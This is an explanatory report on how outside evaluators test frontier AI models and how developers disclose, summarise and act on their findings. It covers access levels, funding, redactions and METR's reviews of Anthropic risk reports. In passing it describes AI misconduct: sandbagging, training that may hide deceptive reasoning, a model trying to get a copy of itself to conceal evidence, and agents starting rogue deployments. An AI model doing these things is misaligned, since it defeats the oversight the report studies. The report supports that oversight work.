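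The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for those released in the second quarter of 2025. Some quarters had only a handful of models, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern within companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

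To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. Several described commercial and political reasons. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product get adopted, affect business metrics or are legally required. The same person linked the low priority given to bias to the political climate. Another said companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Toxic language gets more attention because business customers worry about their reputations.

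Interviewees also gave practical reasons, saying that good methods do not exist for many of the topics, that designing them takes a lot of time, and that some organisations lack the staff. Even a developer that wants to estimate its emissions may struggle, because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are. But developers used to report environmental impacts more often, so a lack of methods cannot fully explain the decline in reporting.

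Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and people who agree to talk about social impacts may care about them more than their colleagues do. The study's scope is a more important limit for safety evidence. Reuel and colleagues left out the joint evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because these mostly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons, so their finding that outsiders report more thoroughly may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities.

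### What evaluators disclose about themselves

*Audit Cards* (2025), which introduced the template of the same name, includes a survey that covers such tests. In the paper's first version, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by both developers and outside bodies. They gave each report a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each part of the template.

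The reports explained reasonably well what the evaluators had tested (an average score of 1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). They were much worse at describing the evaluators' circumstances. Only seven of the 20 specified the resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model, computing power and time. Only three gave details of how evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly discussed the people recruited for human comparison scores rather than the evaluators.

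All three of those reports came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes each scored 0 on this point, so an outside evaluator's name on a report did not guarantee that readers could learn the terms of the work. The score measures only disclosure, so it is not evidence that any of these evaluators behaved improperly.

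The survey also covers only reports published up to February 2025. SecureBio and METR now disclose some of their financial interests and conditions of access. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

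An annual index of company transparency identifies similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but that third-party involvement is still limited, methods unclear and reproducibility poor. Stanford (2025) reports that the researchers scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the companies included have changed, and only six have appeared in all three editions.

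Rankings from different studies can also conflict. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks AI21 first and Anthropic second among those six companies in 2025, with Meta fifth and OpenAI sixth. On social impacts, Reuel and colleagues gave Meta 1.18 out of 3, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and AI21 0.29. The index covers many aspects of a company's current openness, including its training data, whereas the social impact scores average several years of model releases. A company's place in one ranking is a poor guide to how well it reports a particular kind of test.

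### Who pays for outside evaluation

The system card study found that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds outside evaluations. The same funders appeared more often than expected by chance. Some evaluators also received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The study relies on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose, so it would miss undisclosed contracts.

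A funder's influence can extend beyond the organisations it pays directly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's sets of tasks as examples of benchmarks it funded that governments later used. The UK and US institutes ran them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A record that named only the evaluators would omit that the same philanthropic funder had helped pay for some of the tests of both models.

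Philanthropy also funds evaluation work for regulators. Founders Pledge, a charity that makes grants, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force that would run manipulation evaluations for the EU AI Office. It also funded FAR.AI's work on evaluations for a consortium serving the same office. Neither grant came from an AI developer, so both may have made these evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. But if many evaluators share a few funders, a change in one funder's priorities could leave several short of money at once. Funders also influence which risks get tested, since evaluators are more likely to build tests that someone will pay for.

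Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is too unpredictable to sustain the field, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. This would weaken the link between a company and the evaluator of its model, although the companies would still provide the money.

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to one or commissions and pays for it. The company controls the terms in both cases, so payment is only part of its relationship with the evaluator.

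### What the counts leave out

The studies use such different units that their percentages cannot be combined into one estimate of how much testing is independent.

| Source | Unit counted | Sample | Result | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* | Evaluations cited in system cards | 519 evaluations in 75 cards | 68% internal | Tests that no card mentions |
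| Evaluation Cards website | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 134,652 in November 2026 | 92% third-party | Most private tests and human trials |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Pairs of model and benchmark | 49,865 in June 2026 | 98.2% with one reporting party | Results outside the database |
| Reuel and colleagues | Reports on social impacts | 186 at release and 248 later | Average detail of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
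| Staufer and colleagues | Evaluation reports | 20 | 3 gave details of selection, conflicts or contracts | Reports after February 2025 |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Companies | 13 | Average of 40 out of 100 | Results of individual tests |

Counting public documents can't show how many tests a developer ran but did not report. Government institutes may also give a developer findings that neither side publishes. If unpublished tests are mostly internal, the true first-party share is higher than 68%, but the system cards can't show how much higher.

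Public records also omit evaluations that never take place. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A researcher who gives up on a study because of these risks leaves no public record.

A count of external evaluations also cannot show whether a finding influenced a decision. One evaluator might persuade a developer to delay a release, while another's work might appear in the system card without anyone at the company having acted on it. Each would add one to the count. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know what the developer planned before receiving the finding and what it did afterwards.

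It isn't clear that having outsiders run a larger share of tests would always be better. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should report most of the facts relevant to a risk and that third parties need to produce only a small subset. Analysing the evidence is a separate job that may require different skills. On this view, a system card with 90% internal tests could still receive strong scrutiny if outsiders had enough access to check the important ones and challenge the conclusion. The argument depends on that access, because a reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to report may not notice what is missing.

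## How developers report and use outside findings

Before an outside evaluator starts work, the developer has usually chosen which version of the model to share, for how long, and who may publish the results. After the test, the developer writes its own summary and decides whether to change the model or its release plans. Most readers see only the summary, although each earlier decision can affect its contents.

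### Choosing the evaluator

When OpenAI commissions an independent evaluation, it asks an outside team to judge a particular capability using the team's own methods. For GPT-5, the topics included long autonomous tasks, scheming, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI therefore has a large say in which risks outsiders examine.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing of their leading models. OpenAI named all nine of its outside testers for GPT-5. One was a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so "external" can include organisations with a stake in the developer. Google DeepMind said it had picked testers for their expertise but did not name them. xAI said only that it had commissioned outside tests. The Chinese developer Z.ai named a research academy that answers to a government ministry. The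 institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so results for these models count as missing.

Evaluators can also choose which models to evaluate. METR lists 15 evaluation reports. It produced 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, which covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement.

### Access and time

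The access an evaluator gets limits what it can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities make results less dependent on chance, because the evaluator no longer has to estimate them from repeated answers. White-box access covers all the internal workings and lets the evaluator train the model further.

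None of the developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported giving evaluators white-box access. The deepest access any of them reported was to a helpful-only model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI also let several evaluators read GPT-5's chain of thought to check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might mistake sandbagging for a lack of ability.

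The table shows the terms for the five developers that disclosed any. Each time is the longest any one evaluator had, except for Anthropic, where Charnock and colleagues give the time for the two named testers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Time before release | Publication by the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Pre-release version | Less than a week | After company review, with possible redaction |
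| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only model, filters off | Two to three weeks | With approval for pre-release tests; freely for their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Black-box, filters off | Three to five weeks | Not stated; Google wrote the reports itself |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only model, filters off | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redaction |
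| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only model, filters off | Not stated | Freely after release |

Readers gain little from a long period of access if nobody reports the results. xAI allowed the most time but did not name the testers, so readers cannot look for their findings. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators may get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Very short access affects the test itself, because evaluators need time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat surprising results. But a longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule.

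Evaluators also need enough queries. Google and xAI gave their evaluators a higher limit than ordinary customers, while Z.ai set no limit. A limit matters most for tests that need many attempts at each task, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries may look incapable after ten.

Four of the five developers said they do not keep evaluators' prompts or the model's answers, and OpenAI offered not to keep them if asked, where technically feasible. Prompts that a developer keeps could end up in the training data for its next model, and a good score might then show only that the model had seen the questions.

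Companies also start using a model internally before they release it. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company was already using it widely, whereas xAI and Z.ai said outside tests came first. METR examined GPT-5 for strategic sabotage, among other things. A warning about sabotage could still have delayed the public release, but many OpenAI employees would already have been using the model.

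### Who writes the account of the test

OpenAI writes its own summary of an evaluator's main findings and asks the evaluator to check the facts. The two sides may also agree on excerpts from the evaluator's report, but OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. One of its published contract excerpts treats the terms of the agreement as confidential too, so an evaluator may need permission to tell readers which conditions it accepted. Another lets most information, but not trade secrets, become public after two years, when the company will probably have replaced the model.

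For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked outside testers to send it their initial findings. Its own staff then tried to reproduce them on several versions of the model, including the final one. This is useful because outsiders often test an early checkpoint and cannot tell whether the released model behaves the same way. But Anthropic, not the testers, reported how the versions compared.

Google did more of the work itself. Its outside testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data, but Google's experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Readers would need the testers' own severity ratings to see whether the testers disagreed with Google.

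A report can be specific even when the developer has the right to approve it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed OpenAI's approval, but it still estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything.

### An evidence table for Claude Opus 5.5

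Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The table lists the main safety conclusions in the executive summary of the model's system card, with the evidence cited there for each. "None cited" means that the summary mentions no outside finding for that conclusion, though the main sections of the card may contain one.

| Safety conclusion | Developer's own findings | Outside findings | Do they agree? |
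|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons | Results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and several disqualifying weaknesses remained | None cited | No basis for comparison |
| The model is far from replacing research staff, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Capabilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1; internal measures of pace | METR's evaluation | Consistent, according to Anthropic, but METR asked a slightly different question |
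| The risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions is low | Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 | None cited | No basis for comparison |
| The model shows no sign of being able to develop new kinds of cyberattack | Matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card | None cited | No basis for comparison |
| Cyber safeguards are about as robust as those of Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) | None cited | No basis for comparison |
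| The model is broadly as safe in conversation as Opus 5 | Better in long conversations about biological weapons; worse on surveillance and influence operations | None cited | No basis for comparison |

Only one of the six conclusions has an outside finding beside it. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. The system card's executive summary doesn't link Frontier Design's work to any of the six conclusions, so readers have to search the rest of the card to find out what Frontier Design tested.

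The gap is most noticeable for cyberattacks. The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published two months earlier, cited tests by UK AISI on a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can practise attacks. The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 cites only Anthropic's own evaluations, although the newer model did at least as well as Opus 5 on all of them. UK AISI may not have tested Opus 5.5, or its results may appear elsewhere, and Anthropic could have clarified this with one sentence in the summary.

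The Opus 5.5 summary bases its conclusion about misalignment on a report from the month before the model's release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The Opus 5.5 summary keeps that rating and refers readers to the same report. To check the rating, readers would need to know which of the report's findings came from outsiders and which applied to Opus 5.5.

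For AI research, the card's summary also appears in a post on METR's website (METR, 2026). METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Comparing the two texts therefore cannot reveal what Anthropic changed. METR states the terms of this arrangement at the top of its post and adds that the agreement was unpaid.

METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Another tested conceptual reasoning using a collection of arguments that people had rated.

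Anthropic's own conclusion uses a number, a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, while METR considered the similar but distinct question of whether the acceleration was "dramatic". If AI had made research at Anthropic 2.2 times as fast, the increase would exceed Anthropic's figure, but an evaluator could still reasonably decline to call it dramatic. As with Mythos 5.1, METR was not verifying compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, so a "consistent" finding from METR does not confirm Anthropic's conclusion.

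### How often companies visibly respond

Even an accurate summary does not show whether the company did anything about the finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence that companies responded to findings. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

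The researchers then classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

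Casper and colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%), leaving 25 for which a member of the public could trace what the company did. They also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is probably closer to an upper limit on how often companies failed to act, because it can include findings they acted on without publicly linking the fix to the finding. Suppose that Fernhill Labs, the invented evaluator from earlier, discovers that Alder-2 will help users write malicious software, and a week later Alder adds a filter that blocks these requests. The response counts if Alder announces the filter and credits Fernhill, but not if Alder mentions only "improved safeguards" in its release notes.

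The sample may also miss findings that companies acted on. An evaluator working before release may report a weakness privately, and the developer may fix it before anyone publishes. If the confidentiality agreement keeps the weakness out of the final report, the study cannot count the finding or the fix. The sample may also miss findings that companies chose to ignore, because evaluators may find these harder to publish. It is unclear which gap has the larger effect.

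A developer's documented response to a finding may also fail to solve the problem. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. In some of OpenAI's own incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out whether training had removed a behaviour or hidden it, and an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide that access.

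Still, the study identifies a gap in public records. A company that fixes a weakness could usually disclose the fix and credit the evaluator without explaining how to exploit the weakness. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. If companies had a deadline to respond, readers could at least tell whether a company disagreed with a finding or never answered it.

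### Confidentiality and implied endorsement

Some critics object that a selective summary can make an evaluator appear to endorse a model when it examined only one question. For example, the announcement of Opus 5.5 says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own automated test of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Both sentences may be true, but a reader could easily assume that METR contributed to the second result. METR says in its post that it did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties.

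Evaluators have limited power to prevent this. NPR describes their relationship with developers as lopsided because no uniform rules govern it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. It also finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) and Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) question how much developers' recent promises of greater access will achieve.

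Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. An evaluator who studies a company's filters may learn how to get around them, and a leak would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with grey-box access could use the model's probabilities to work out details of its size and design, which competitors would like to know. People who evaluate several companies' models could also accidentally pass knowledge from one company to another. OpenAI says it also reviews reports for factual accuracy, and an evaluator who has had a model for only a week could well misunderstand how it works.

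These reasons justify removing certain details, but not leaving out an unfavourable conclusion. A developer could report that an evaluator had defeated its filter while withholding the prompts used. SecureBio's terms already allow developers to protect business information but not to hide poor performance.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage many of the security risks with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away. These measures need staff, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. They conclude that the benefits of more access might outweigh the difficulties, partly because companies already agree to outside assessments that no law requires. However, a company that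 accepts limited access may not be willing to allow more.

The summary for Opus 5.5 could have reduced the risk of implied endorsement by naming METR's two questions and stating that METR did not assess alignment. This would have followed OpenAI's recommendation that a report on an outside evaluation specify which claim the test was designed to examine. A link to the evaluator's own report also helps, provided that the evaluator controls the wording.

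### What the rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. They are exempt if the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

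Signatories to the Code must also give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing power. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. They must also send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify having used none. The AI Office may therefore see evidence that is not public.

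The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define how much is enough. It allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

- Best practice would be black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- The state of the art would be grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
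- More innovative practice would be white-box access and comprehensive information, for a very large advance in capabilities or a release that depends on the results.

This is the researchers' own interpretation. The Code's examples of adequate access go beyond the lowest level and include access to a model's internal activity, which no developer in the institute's comparison reported providing. If regulators accepted black-box access as best practice, a developer could comply while giving evaluators access that Charnock and colleagues consider too limited for high-confidence results.

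California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. The law doesn't require them to use any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it had used none. If a developer reports that evaluators were involved, readers can't tell from that alone whether the evaluators agreed with its conclusion.

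In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge covers the companies' safety practices as well as their models. NPR reports that the steps are voluntary.

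## How outside assessors rely on developers' evidence

An outsider who wants to assess a company's safety practices as well as its models cannot produce most of the evidence alone. The developer knows how it trained a model, how its own staff use it and what has gone wrong. An assessor can ask about these things and check some of the answers, but has to take the others on trust.

Buck works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. In the LessWrong essay on third-party risk assessment mentioned earlier, Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR generated a fact when it measured how long a software task GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete. An assessor analyses evidence when they read a developer's argument that its model is safe and judge whether the conclusion follows. Either job can go wrong on its own, since an analyst can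 reason soundly from a number that the developer got wrong, and a tester can measure something correctly but misjudge what it means for safety.

### Ways to check what a developer supplies

The easiest check is to ask the developer for a written statement. This can cover things no outside test could reveal, such as how the model was trained, and it puts the developer on record with a claim that would be embarrassing if it proved false. But the assessor learns only what the developer believes or is willing to say.

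Raw data, such as transcripts of tests, lets the assessor judge whether the company's summary is fair, although the company may have chosen the sample. Interviews can expose differences between the official account and what staff know. Replication gives the assessor a result of their own, but nobody can easily repeat an expensive training run. Watching the company's systems at work provides evidence that is harder to stage than a document, but the assessor sees only what happens during the visit.

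Financial auditors also work largely from evidence that the audited company prepares, and their rules for using it are much more developed. Under the International Standards on Auditing, written statements from managers are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. An external auditor who uses the work of a company's internal auditors must first assess their competence and objectivity, and must repeat some of their work. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the equivalent standards for AI as nascent, so AI assessors mostly must negotiate their checks with each developer.

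### METR's review of October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument and describes how METR checked it.

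The official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team at METR. The team received the full report and a version with confidential details redacted. It also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint. METR describes no new tests of the models. It already had its own estimates of how long a task they could complete, but it had not made them for this review.

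METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which is a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and explain briefly. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Among other things, the checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that:

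- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to its autonomy or AI research thresholds;
- training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its chain of thought;
- nobody had seen the model do badly on tests on purpose at any stage of training;
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

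If any of these assumptions were false, a reassuring test result could be misleading. For example, if training had penalized the model for writing down deceptive plans, finding no such plans in its chain of thought would be much weaker evidence that it had none.

METR published the questions but not the answers. It says it currently can't publish the answers and gives no specific reason, though it was working under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. An employee who knew an answer was wrong could then object, which would partly make up for the lack of public scrutiny.

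In one checklist answer, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer could easily have been an honest mistake, but if METR had stopped at the checklist, it would have relied on that answer.

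METR got less evidence from interviews. It wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, so Anthropic posted a call for volunteers. METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this only weakly supports the company's answers, because one employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of every subject on the list.

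The table shows how far METR checked five kinds of information from Anthropic.

| Subject | What Anthropic supplied | METR's check | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist answers in general | Confirmations or refusals, with explanations | One employee interview | The questions only |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | An answer, later corrected | Request for details | A revised risk report and METR's account of the correction |
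| Accuracy of internal monitoring | Further evidence on request | Considered a test of its own but judged it unlikely to be useful | That Anthropic supplied evidence |
| Growth in computing power between models | Estimates and some of the method | Could not directly verify the estimates | That METR received an estimate |
| Whistleblowing | A statement that nobody had reported a breach of policy related to sabotage | None described | The statement |

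Readers can end up relying on an assessor for a figure that the assessor took from the developer, as happened with Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute". Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used the estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR, the assessor, agreed that Anthropic should redact them, along with some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed, and said that no other redactions were material to its assessment.

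Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when a public conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state, and adds that the term is not a criticism. The practice can tell the public something useful without giving trade secrets to competitors. But the public learns less from it when the assessor could not check the private facts either.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked, and justified by the need to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. This gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had not quietly removed material elsewhere in the report.

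METR judged separately whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with each claim. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three main supporting claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might follow misaligned goals without spelling out its reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss those goals. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

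An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raises three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points between the two versions, which is a good reason to involve an assessor before a report is final. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, as the non-disclosure agreement required, but made no changes. METR says the process did not change its conclusions or tone.

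The review is mainly useful as a check on Anthropic's reasoning and on how fairly the company presented its evidence. It adds little new measurement of the risk, because Anthropic had produced or selected most of the evidence.

### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) analyzed evidence from developers together with METR's own evaluations and public sources such as system cards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

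The assessment examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI over a month, so it was not tied to the release of a particular model.

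METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the companies had no right to approve the text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and in response to their comments it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

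METR states at the top of the report that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is more informative than saying nothing, but METR decided what counted as important and admits that the decision was subjective. It also acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note in the text, so the statement does not mean that the companies removed very little.

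Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without any public notice. If a company had left after reading an unflattering private report, readers would not know that it had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but companies with worse results would have had more reason to leave, so the report is a poor guide to companies that don't appear in it.

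METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's option to leave silently and led it to set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but because of these choices, a lack of criticism of one company is not a finding in that company's favour.

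Avoiding comparisons between companies may have helped METR get the information. Buck points out that comparable assessments put more pressure on companies to improve, but also give them more to lose by sharing private information. A company that suspects it is behind its competitors would have a reason to refuse.

### What changed later in 2026

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026. This appears to be the work behind its November study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR had collected similar material from four companies in the pilot, but this time it examined one in much greater depth. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years,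 mostly because of help from AI.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of Anthropic's report from August 2026 and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's position on the threshold if it had seen only the published report.

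Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. METR had very good access, but the public could not examine some of the most important evidence.

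Another section of the same risk report received a much lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The two reviews came out 16 days apart, and a reader told only that "METR reviewed the risk report" could not tell how much they differed. The difference matters for Claude Opus 5.5 because Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment in that model's system card refers to the same risk report.

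In the pilot, METR drew on what the companies agreed to supply. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* instead starts from the questions the public needs evidence about, and proposes how developers could work with METR to produce and share that evidence. One part covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. The others cover whether internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

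Setting out the questions in advance should make gaps easier to see. If a developer declined to share its incident records, an assessor could list them as missing evidence. Setting out the questions would also address another problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, so it is premature to talk mainly about verification.

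### Four levels of trust in the developer

Reports would be easier to compare if each stated how far the assessor trusted the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | How much the auditor relies on the developer's word | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily; the auditor mainly assesses a particular system using information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
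| AAL-2 | Less; the auditor sees more non-public information and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again; the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

Suppose Alder claims it never trained Alder-2 to hide a capability. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept a written statement and a few supporting documents. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read training records and interview engineers. Those records could still be incomplete or false. An auditor at AAL-4 would have to rule out that possibility, which would take far more than one interview with a volunteer.

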